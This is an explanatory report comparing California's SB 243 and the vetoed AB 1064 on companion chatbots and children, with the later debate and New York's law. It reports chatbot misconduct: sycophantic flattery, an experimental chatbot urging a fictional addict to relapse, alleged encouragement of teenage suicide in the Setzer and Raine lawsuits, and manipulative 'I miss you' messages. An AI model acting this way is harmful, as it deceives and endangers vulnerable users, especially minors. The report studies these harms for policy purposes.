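# California's SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064: two bills on children and companion chatbots, and what followed

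## Companion chatbots and the two bills of 2025

On 13 October 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which places safety duties on companies that offer companion chatbots. Hours later, as Newsday (2025) reported, he vetoed Assembly Bill 1064 (AB 1064), which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He objected that the bill might turn into a ban on minors using chatbots at all.

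SB 243 became law as part of a larger package. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists 16 bills, including one on age verification by operating systems and app stores and another on warning labels for social media. The governor could have signed AB 1064 as well. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the legislators behind the two bills supported each other's measures and would have welcomed it if he had signed both.

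### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with its user. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a distant precursor, ELIZA, which imitated conversation by matching patterns in the user's words to scripted replies. Large language models instead compose new text using patterns learned from vast amounts of writing.

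Some companies sell chatbots specifically as companions. *SB 243* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, uses Replika and Character.AI as examples. Users choose a ready-made character or create their own, and can give it a backstory that serves as its memories. Extra control over the companion's looks, traits or voice usually costs $10 to $20 a month, and Replika charges for some types of relationship, such as partner or spouse. Some companion chatbots message inactive users with lines like "I miss you". Committee staff thought such messages could amount to emotional manipulation when sent to a lonely person.

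General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are sold for many uses, from homework to programming. They can also act as companions, because they are built on the same kind of model as companion chatbots, can draw on earlier conversations and will role-play on request. The committee's staff cited a New York Times profile of a woman who had asked ChatGPT to play the part of an inattentive boyfriend and then fell in love with it. They also cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset used it as a companion, though that subset reported greater loneliness. It is unclear from the survey whether lonely people seek out the chatbot or the chatbot makes them lonelier. Trade groups led by TechNet, which represents large technology companies, argued that a definition based on a user's "social needs" was too vague, and asked whether it would cover a practice job interview.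 Staff answered that the phrase refers to the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family, and that a mock interview would not normally qualify.

Legislators were particularly worried about sycophancy in both kinds of product, meaning a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or safety. Sycophancy arises because developers train models to produce more of the replies people rate highly, and people often rate agreement and praise highly whether or not they benefit from it. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the staff analysis prepared after the veto, cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a chatbot urged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs again so that he could get through his working week. Williams and colleagues had trained their models on feedback from simulated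 users, so the result is evidence of what training for approval can produce, but only weak evidence of how often commercial products behave that way. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. It had congratulated one user who reported giving up medication after a spiritual awakening.

### How many teenagers use them

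The bills' supporters relied on a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit group that rates media and technology for families and campaigns on children's safety online. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives these figures for Americans aged 13 to 17:

- 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and over half used one at least a few times a month.
- About a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, romance or practice at conversation.
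- About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends.
- Among users, about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did.

The survey questioned 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025 and, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that a person can text or talk with at any time. Tools like ChatGPT counted if teenagers used them in that way. Michael Robb, one of the researchers behind the survey, told Education Week (2025) that the headline percentage was so high that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought the true number was large.

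Common Sense Media avoided this problem in a later survey by asking children about their behaviour. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot. Of those who used any AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or a little under a third of all the children surveyed. The age range and the question differ from those of 2025, but the result suggests that the one-in-three figure for social use is a better guide than the 72%.

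### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Staff analyses of both bills discuss the deaths of teenagers at length and cite two cases most often. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that October. She alleges that the company used addictive design and sexual content to hold her son's attention, and that he formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one of its chatbots. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she also claims that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it seconds before he died.

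In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and coached him in planning his death. No court had tried either case when the Legislature voted, so legislators were acting on the families' allegations and on published extracts from the conversations.

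Character.AI is a companion service, while OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, so a law confined to products marketed as companions would cover Character.AI but not ChatGPT. Staff working on AB 1064 stated that its definition covered the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used.

### Two authors and one sponsor

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, wrote SB 243, with Senator Josh Becker as joint author. Garcia campaigned for it with Padilla and testified at several hearings. The bill had no outside sponsor, the Sacramento term for a group that promotes a bill and often helps draft it.

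Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from Orinda, introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act. She also chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, which SB 243 had to pass through. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, had already recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In July 2025, it described the bill as a measure to "ban these products for minors". That description is in tension with the later argument that AB 1064 was not a ban, although the bill did not reach its final wording until two months afterward.

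### How SB 243 shrank

The first version of SB 243 addressed habit-forming features of chatbots as well as suicide. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), it would have required an operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users, to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supported the bill at the time, explained that digital products have long used such rewards to keep people engaged, often harming their mental health. Operators would also have had to remind every user, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the chatbot was not human. Outside auditors would have checked compliance.

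The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill, arguing that its ban on unpredictable rewards restricted speech for adults as well as children and would have to survive the strictest First Amendment test. Trade groups objected to the cost of audits and to lawsuits over trivial lapses, such as a glitch that delayed one reminder. The Assembly committee's staff were not persuaded by the objection to audits, writing in July that audits keep companies from "grading their own homework".

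The amendments of 4 September nonetheless removed the audits and the ban on unpredictable rewards, and limited the recurring reminders to users whom the operator knows to be minors. In its analysis for the final vote, *SB 243* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee also noted new exemptions and a later starting date. The amended bill did contain one protection that the July version had lacked, a duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for known minors. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the legislators had consulted the governor's office on the changes, and Padilla spoke of close collaboration with it.

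Several child-safety groups then withdrew their support for the bill, days before its final passage. The Tech Oversight Project complained that the amendments "set the lowest possible bar" and objected to exemptions for products such as video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians feared that parents would wrongly believe their children were safe and that other states would copy a weak model. They wanted the audits restored. Common Sense Media also withdrew, and its founder, James Steyer, called AB 1064 "the bill that matters". Mothers Against Media Addiction dropped its support too and blamed technology companies for weakening the text. The California State Association of Psychiatrists remained on the list of supporters.

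The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, both funded by large technology companies, came to favour SB 243 as the milder alternative, while TechNet still had reservations about both bills. Padilla defended SB 243 on practical grounds, telling Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but that no protections would become law without a majority and the governor's signature.

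### How AB 1064 shrank

The original version of AB 1064 was much broader than later ones. CalMatters' *AB 1064*, which reproduces the successive versions, shows that it would have created a state standards board to sort AI products for children by level of risk. The bill covered any AI system that children were highly likely to use. Developers would have submitted risk assessments to the board, and companion chatbots likely to create a lasting emotional attachment in a child would have been prohibited.

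Because the state's budget was strained, Bauer-Kahan accepted cuts in the Assembly's appropriations committee that removed the board. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* (2025), the version that remained in July directly prohibited harmful companion chatbots, as well as systems that collected children's biometric data, gave children social scores, read their emotions or scraped images of their faces from the internet. A separate rule required developers to get consent before training AI on a child's personal information. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop it after trade groups argued that nobody could review data gathered at such scale item by item. Further Senate amendments removed everything except the provisions on companion chatbots.

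The bill became stricter in one respect even as it narrowed. The July text prohibited harmful companion chatbots only if a company intended them for children. For the rest, developers only had to take reasonable steps to keep children away. The final text applied the foreseeability test to any companion chatbot that an operator made available to a child, regardless of its intended audience. That change made general-purpose products central to the debate.

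Tech Oversight California estimated that the industry spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the year's AI bills. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors, bought more than 90 online advertisements on California politics, including over two dozen against AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which supported AB 1064, reported spending over $94,000 on lobbying for that and other bills in the first half of the year. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supported AB 1064.

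### The votes and the veto

When the second house amends a bill, the house that first passed it must vote again on the new text. Each bill therefore went through three floor votes.

| Bill | First house | Second house | Final vote in first house |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Senate, 28 to 5 | Assembly, 59 to 1 | Senate, 33 to 3 |
| AB 1064 | Assembly, 59 to 12 | Senate, 31 to 6 | Assembly, 60 to 8 |

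Three Assembly members who had opposed the broader AB 1064 voted for the narrower one. No member moved from yes to no.

A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it with his objections to the house where it began. According to the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, the bill still becomes law if two-thirds of the members of each house then vote for it. That requires 54 of the Assembly's 80 members and 27 of the Senate's 40. AB 1064 had originally passed with more than enough votes to meet that threshold, 60 in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate. However, the Legislature does not have to vote on overriding a veto, and Capitol Weekly explains that its rules allow only 60 days to do so, not counting joint recesses.

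The Legislature did not vote on overriding the veto. GovBuddy's *AB 1064* lists no action between the veto and 22 January 2026, when the Assembly struck the matter from its file. CalMatters (2024) found that the Legislature had not attempted an override since 1979, although about 90% of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support. A large majority for a bill is therefore weak evidence that legislators will override a veto by a governor of their own party. The political scientist Dan Schnur attributed this reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection.

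### The initiative route

After the veto, Common Sense Media turned to the ballot initiative, which lets Californians make law without the Legislature or the governor. Proponents of an initiative statute draft an ordinary law and gather signatures to put it before the voters. They need valid signatures equal to five percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which came to 546,651 for the November 2026 ballot (California Secretary of State, 2026). An amendment to the state constitution needed 874,641. Election officials can test a petition by checking a random sample of its signatures. Initiatives appear only on statewide general election ballots, so proponents who missed November 2026 would have had to wait until 2028.

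## What each bill required of a chatbot company

SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, while AB 1064 never took effect. Some summaries of SB 243 are unreliable because legislators changed the bill late. Almost two weeks after the Legislature had removed audits from the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies to prepare for them in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies Deploying AI Assistants* (2025). The final wording of SB 243 is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The version of AB 1064 that reached the governor is in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation.

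### Which chatbots each text covers

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The operator's purpose in building or advertising the system is irrelevant. *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, therefore concludes that the law covers many general-purpose models, since users can prompt them to behave like people.

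Legislative staff have described SB 243's scope differently. An Assembly floor analysis from September 2025 contrasted "general-use models" such as ChatGPT with platforms marketed as companions. By July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026) stated that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The statute's wording favours the later view, but trade groups quoted in the 2026 analysis pointed out that the courts had not yet had a chance to interpret SB 243.

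The law exempts three kinds of product:

- Bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
- Video game bots that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.
- Stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship with the user or produce responses likely to stir emotions.

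SB 243's exemptions for games and speakers are narrow. A game character that could discuss a player's depression would lose the exemption, and the bill would cover it if it could also meet the player's social needs.

AB 1064 took its definition from a New York law passed earlier in 2025, according to the California Legislature's post-veto analysis. It applied to generative AI systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

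- Retaining information about past sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage further engagement.
- Asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- Sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot with only two of these features fell outside the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls SB 243's definition slightly broader than New York's because it does not mention memory or unprompted questions. SB 243's definition is also slightly broader than AB 1064's for the same reason.

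AB 1064 exempted customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It had no exemption for video games or smart speakers. Its definition of an operator expressly included state and local government agencies.

### How a company decides who is a minor

SB 243 reserves some protections for a user "that the operator knows is a minor". It does not define "knows" or require operators to ask users their age. A 14-year-old who never reveals her age receives only the protections that every user gets. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that some child-safety groups considered SB 243 the weaker bill because a company could easily claim not to know that a user was a minor.

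It is less clear what happens when a company's own records suggest that a user is a child, for example when the user mentions starting ninth grade. ZwillGen advises operators to plan for chat histories that clearly indicate age. Senator Padilla's follow-up bill, SB 300, proposed to specify "actual knowledge". The Assembly committee called this a clarification, while the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) described it as changing the threshold. The state's pediatricians supported SB 300 because they believed it would make companies act when circumstances suggested that a user was probably underage, which is close to the opposite of what "actual knowledge" normally means.

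Another 2025 law, AB 1043, makes it harder for app developers to claim they don't know a user's age. Operating systems and app stores will have to tell an app which age bracket a user belongs to. Under the law, a developer that receives this signal has actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores it. ZwillGen notes that the law appears to apply only to downloaded apps, so it is less certain what an operator knows about the age of someone who opens the chatbot in a browser.

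AB 1043's signal will probably come too late to matter for SB 243's duties to minors. AB 1043 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, deletes SB 243's duties to known minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no separate date for that deletion, so under California's usual rule the deletion takes effect the same day as AB 1043.

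Before 1 January 2027, AB 1064 would have treated a user as a child only if the operator had actual knowledge that the user was one, a standard similar to SB 243's. From that date, it would have treated every user as a child unless the operator had "reasonably determined" otherwise. The bill copied this two-stage rule from SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds.

The reversal matters most for users a company knows nothing about. SB 243 lets the company treat them as adults, while AB 1064 would have required it to treat them as children from 2027. AB 1064 left the method of age assurance open, so a company could have argued that an app store signal, an estimate based on behaviour or an identity document check was reasonable. A company that preferred not to check ages could have offered everyone a chatbot that met the standard for children.

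### What the company must do

Several of SB 243's duties apply whatever the user's age. An operator must:

- tell users clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled;
- maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of it online;
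- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors; and
- report each year, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

For a user it knows to be a minor, the operator must also:

- disclose that the user is talking to AI, even if nobody would be misled;
- remind the user at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; and
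- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from generating sexually explicit images or video, or from telling the minor outright to take part in sexually explicit conduct.

The suicide protocol is the most demanding of these duties, since an operator without one may not let its chatbot engage with users at all. The law does not specify what an adequate protocol contains beyond the crisis referral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to this open-ended wording in an earlier draft, in a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, but the wording is still in the law. To detect users in crisis, an operator may also have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information, which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks could conflict with privacy law.

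The annual report must give the number of crisis referrals from the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. It may not include personal information, and the Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from it. Neither bill requires any other regular public reporting. The psychiatrists who supported SB 243 expected figures on suicidal thoughts among minors, but the final text requires only a total number of referrals for all users. That total will be hard to interpret, since a company could report more referrals than a competitor because its users are in greater distress, because it has more users or because its detection works better.

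SB 243's restrictions on sexual content are also narrower than some descriptions of them, including Newsom's veto message, which said the law requires operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material". The law requires only reasonable measures, so an operator can comply even if explicit material sometimes gets through. The ban on explicit material also covers only visuals. A sexual role-play in text with a 13-year-old would not breach this provision unless the chatbot directly stated that the child should engage in sexually explicit conduct. SB 300 proposed to remove both limits.

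AB 1064 contained none of these notices, reminders or reports. It had a single rule: an operator could not make a companion chatbot available to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six kinds of behaviour:

1. Encouraging the child to engage in self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating.
2. Offering mental health therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or discouraging the child from turning to a professional or suitable adult for help.
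3. Encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity, including the creation of child sexual abuse material.
4. Engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child.
5. Putting validation of what the user believes, prefers or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.
6. Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the safeguards against the other five.

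Because of the rule's double negative, compliance depended on whether the chatbot could still foreseeably engage in explicit role-play with a child, even if the operator had a policy against it or had taken sensible precautions. The bill did not define foreseeability or name a test that a company could pass to prove compliance. The central issue in the veto became whether any chatbot built on a large language model could have met the standard.

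The fifth item would have restricted sycophancy. The Legislature's post-veto analysis summarises it as "excessive sycophancy", but the prohibition does not use the word "excessive", so a single flattering answer that put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts could arguably have shown that the chatbot was capable of the prohibited behaviour. The fourth item covered written exchanges as well as images, so it would have applied to the text role-play that SB 243's limits largely don't cover.

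### What counts as a violation

An operator violates SB 243 by failing to do something the bill requires, such as publishing its suicide protocol, even if no one is harmed. A chatbot can also hurt a child without its operator violating the bill, if the operator has sent every reminder, maintained a sound protocol and taken reasonable measures.

AB 1064 would have prohibited operators from making an unsafe chatbot available to a child, whether or not a harmful conversation took place. For example, if a companion app was foreseeably capable of encouraging an eating disorder, its operator would have broken the law by letting a 12-year-old use it, even if she only discussed football. A harmful conversation would have been strong evidence of what the chatbot could do.

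### Who can enforce it, and for how much

SB 243 lets anyone, including an adult, sue if a violation causes them "injury in fact." Claimants can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, and can obtain a court order to stop the violation. Because of the $1,000 minimum, they need not prove financial loss, according to ZwillGen. They must still show an injury, and the National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) predicts extensive litigation over what qualifies.

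SB 243 creates no civil penalty and gives no public official specific power to enforce it. It leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general could still bring a case under those.

Under AB 1064, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation without showing that a child had been harmed. A child who had suffered actual harm, or a parent or guardian acting for that child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages. The bill set no minimum award for families and gave adults harmed by a chatbot no right to sue for their own injuries.

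Enforcing the $25,000 penalty would have required state staff. The California Department of Justice expected to need one deputy attorney general, one legal secretary and $100,000 for expert consultants. That is a small team for an industry that includes some of the world's largest companies, which suggests that the attorney general would have brought a few prominent cases and left many disputes to families.

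| Question | SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots? | Any AI system capable of meeting a user's social needs, with three exemptions | Generative AI that combines personalised memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue, with exemptions for business and technical tools |
| Who is a minor? | A user the operator knows is a minor | Until 2027, a user the operator actually knows is a child; afterwards, any user the operator has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
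| What must the company do? | Give notices, maintain a suicide protocol and report yearly; for known minors, also send three-hour reminders and take reasonable measures on sexual content | Keep children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of six harmful behaviours |
| What is a violation? | Failing to carry out a listed duty | Making such a chatbot available to a child, even if no harm follows |
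| Who enforces it, and for how much? | Anyone injured: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Attorney general: $25,000 per violation; harmed child: actual and punitive damages; legal fees for both |

### A teenager's seven-hour conversation

SB 243 required companion chatbot operators to remind users they knew were minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot was not human. If an operator knew a user was 15 and she talked to the chatbot for seven hours without a break or a reminder, the operator failed to give two required reminders.

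The law does not define "per violation". If each of the two missed reminders counts separately, the minimum award is $2,000. If the whole conversation counts as one violation, it is $1,000. In a class action, which Crowell & Moring warned companies to expect, the minimum total for 10,000 minors with one such conversation each would be $20 million or $10 million. A teenager who could prove $5,000 in actual losses, such as the cost of therapy, would recover $5,000 however the court counted the reminders.

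She might also recover nothing. She can recover only if the missed reminders injured her, and the company's lawyer would argue that a notice at the third hour would have changed little. She might reply that she lost sleep or became more dependent on the chatbot, but SB 243 does not specify whether that is enough.

AB 1064 did not require reminders, so the same facts would have led to a different result. The attorney general would have had to show that the app was foreseeably capable of one of the six behaviours. If the attorney general succeeded, the operator would have owed the state $25,000 for making the app available to the teenager, assuming that one child's access is one violation. AB 1064 did not define "violation" any more precisely than SB 243, so the state could have argued that there was more than one. To recover money herself, the teenager would have had to prove actual harm from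 the operator's decision to offer her an unsafe chatbot.

AB 1064 would have required nothing more of an operator whose chatbot was safe in all six respects, however long a child stayed online. The sixth behaviour concerned engagement, but only where pursuing it overrode the other safeguards.

### A homework helper with a memory

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for algebra. It remembers that he struggles with fractions and adjusts its explanations, and he never discusses his private life with it.

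SB 243 probably applies, because the chatbot can meet social needs even though this pupil does not use it that way. The operator might invoke the exemption for productivity and technical assistance, but that exemption covers bots "used only for" such purposes, and other people use the same chatbot for companionship. Even a specialised education product could fall under the law. Crowell & Moring give the example of a "study buddy" that encourages pupils and keeps up a continuing dialogue. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* reported TechNet's warning that an earlier draft could cover Google Gemini and education software.

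SB 243 would change little for the pupil, who could keep using the chatbot. The operator must have a suicide protocol and show the general warning about minors. If it knows his age, it must also tell him that he is talking to AI, limit sexual content and interrupt study sessions longer than three hours.

AB 1064 would have treated a chatbot as a companion only if it remembered past interactions, asked unprompted emotional questions, and sustained a dialogue about personal matters. A tutoring chatbot that asked only about fractions would have fallen outside the bill, but one that began sessions by asking a student how he felt about school and returned to his answers week after week would probably have met the definition.

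It is hard to say whether AB 1064 would have judged the chatbot by its conversations with this pupil or by how it behaves with users generally, because the bill referred to a relationship with "a user", which could mean either. If the product as a whole counted as a companion, the operator would have had to rule out all six behaviours before letting him use it for algebra, or offer children a version without unprompted emotional questions. That version would have lacked one of the three features required of a companion, so the operator could have kept the memory that made it useful for homework.

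## The veto, and whether AB 1064 would have been a ban

Newsom accepted the bill's aim in his veto message, which the California Legislature's post-veto analysis reprints. He called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" and agreed that society had a responsibility to deal with them.

He then cited SB 243 as a step he had already taken, but made it sound broader than it is. He overstated its limits on sexual material, and he listed the AI disclosure and break reminders as protections for minors without mentioning that operators must provide them only to users they know are minors.

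Newsom objected that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. The bill did not prohibit chatbots for minors outright, so he was predicting how companies would react, but he named no clause that would cause that reaction. He also moved from companion chatbots, the subject of the bill, to "conversational AI tools" in general. In the last paragraph of his veto message, he dropped the "may" and promised an approach that would not "effectively ban" the technology.

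Newsom also argued in the message that adolescents must learn to use AI safely, understand how it works and check its output for bias and misinformation. They can learn all of that from a chatbot that does not act as a friend, so the argument counts against AB 1064 only if the bill would also have made general-purpose chatbots unavailable to them. He ended by promising to work with legislators on a new bill the following year.

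### How a safety rule could become a ban

The bill's opponents had already given the reasoning that the veto message left out. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told legislators that AB 1064 "effectively BANS" under-18s from general-purpose AI. As quoted in the post-veto analysis, it argued that no operator of a general-purpose product could rule out all the listed behaviours, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking. Since operators would risk penalties and lawsuits, their safest course would be to exclude everyone under 18.

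The coalition gave the example of a user who asks for advice on healthy eating or losing weight. Most people would find the answer useful, but someone with an eating disorder might take it as encouragement, and the chatbot has no information about the disorder unless the user mentions it. The coalition also described a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa Claus is real. AB 1064 would have barred a chatbot from putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, so a kindly "yes" could have been prohibited. The coalition also asked whether a chatbot should coldly tell a child that a sick parent is going to die.

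Five business groups signed CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), which added that some children will lie about their age and some users will find ways around any restriction. Because both are foreseeable, the groups expected companies to either withhold their chatbots or demand intrusive proof of age. They also argued that the bill was probably unconstitutional, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

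Parts of the letter are weak. The groups criticize a test based on whether a company intended its chatbot for children, which the Legislature had already removed from the bill. They also estimate that the bill could cost the state between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, a range they reached by assuming that California would miss out on most of AI's contribution to economic growth. It is hard to imagine a law on children's companion chatbots having that effect.

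### The supporters' reading

Legislative staff described AB 1064 as a narrow bill with a "closed list" of the most harmful behaviours. A court could not have added to the six behaviours listed, and the bill would not have restricted a chatbot merely for being distracting or often wrong about history. Supporters could also point to the word "foreseeably" and to the definition of a companion chatbot, which required three features at once.

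Legislative staff had said that the bill covered some general-purpose chatbots, so its supporters could not argue that such products were outside it. Their coalition also complained that companion features regularly appear in products built for other purposes. Both sides therefore agreed that the bill could cover a product like ChatGPT, but they disagreed about whether its operator could comply without turning minors away.

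The word "foreseeably" would have protected operators less than it seems. In negligence law, a foreseeable risk is roughly one that a reasonable person would anticipate, which excludes freak events. An operator might therefore not have been responsible for an output that a skilled attacker extracted after hours of effort. But companies that test language models know that the models sometimes fail in ordinary use. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation out of 100,000. If minors hold a million conversations with it each day, the company can expect about ten such failures daily. AB 1064 set no acceptable failure rate, so careful testing could have produced the evidence that a failure was foreseeable.

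The supporters' evidence also supports this conclusion. They reported that the chatbots they had tested, including Meta AI and Character.AI, "easily" produced harmful sexual content and dangerous advice. If so, companies would have had to change any of those products that met the definition of a companion, or stop offering them to minors.

The three-part definition gave companies a better way to avoid the bill's restrictions. CCIA and its allies were right that most chatbots keep some context and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them, but the third feature, unprompted questions about emotions, is easier to remove. The groups replied that "emotion-based" was undefined. They also made the strained argument that a chatbot checking whether a user needs anything might be asking about a desire, and hence an emotion. Their better example was a chatbot that prompts children to write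 about their feelings, a practice mental health professionals often recommend. That chatbot would have met this part of the definition, and a company might have had to withdraw or redesign it.

A company that offered minors a general-purpose chatbot designed not to ask unprompted emotional questions would still have taken some legal risk, because the language model might occasionally ask one. A cautious or small company might have preferred to exclude minors. But even the coalition predicted to legislators that many developers would limit "access and the types of information users can receive", and children can still use a limited chatbot. A total ban was possible but unlikely. The prediction of a ban is much more plausible for products sold specifically as companions, since removing the emotional questions would remove much of what their users come for.

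### Which clauses the objection fits

The coalition's objection is strongest against the clause on validation, which could prohibit a comforting falsehood even if it put nobody at risk. A chatbot could avoid the Santa Claus problem by suggesting that the child ask a parent. Other cases are harder to avoid, because children often ask whether their drawings are good or their friends are right, and developers have not found a reliable way to stop models from flattering people. Critics quoted by Axios also objected that the clause would make companies and regulators the judges of what is factual.

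The diet example is less convincing. AB 1064 prohibited *encouraging* disordered eating, and ordinary advice about vegetables does not do that. An operator could also refuse to give a plan for eating very little to any user it knows is a child, without knowing who has an eating disorder. Some healthy teenagers would lose an answer they could have used safely, but that is a much smaller loss than losing the chatbot.

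The objection is weakest against the clause on erotic or sexually explicit interactions. A company can usually recognise these exchanges without knowing the child's medical history or state of mind, can screen replies before the child sees them, and loses nothing of educational value by blocking them. The coalition did not use this clause in its examples. But no filter catches everything, and AB 1064 set no standard for how well a filter had to work. Legislators could have addressed much of the objection by keeping the list, rewriting the validation clause and requiring reasonable measures against the rest.

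### Character.AI shuts minors out

On 29 October 2025, just over two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The change was to take full effect by 25 November. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. No California law required the change. SB 243 was not yet in force and does not require operators to exclude anyone.

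Character.AI was facing lawsuits from several families, including Megan Garcia's. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* notes that the company and Google settled several of these suits in January 2026. Character.AI's decision to exclude children supports the coalition's assumption about corporate behaviour, because it suggests that a company under legal pressure may find it easier to exclude children than to make a product safe for them. It does not show that companies offering general-purpose chatbots would have done the same. Character.AI's main product was conversation with invented characters, the kind of product AB 1064 was written for, and teenagers who lost it could still use other chatbots for schoolwork.

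### New York's S 9051

New York has since enacted a broader law. Its Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Common Sense Media, AB 1064's sponsor, helped develop the law with the state's attorney general, Letitia James. Several clauses in the final text resemble AB 1064's, including those on self-harm, disordered eating, sexual content and engagement that overrides safeguards (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026).

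The New York law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, so an operator cannot escape it by removing emotional questions. Exemptions for customer service and technical assistance apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that an operator may not provide to minors. Several go well beyond AB 1064:

- Suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions.
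- Presenting outputs as the chatbot's own opinions.
- Flattering the user, whether or not the flattery affects accuracy or safety.
- Using health information or "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before.

The memory rule could affect the 15-year-old who uses a chatbot for algebra. If his trouble with fractions counts as a personal matter, the chatbot would not be allowed to use what he told it about fractions last week.

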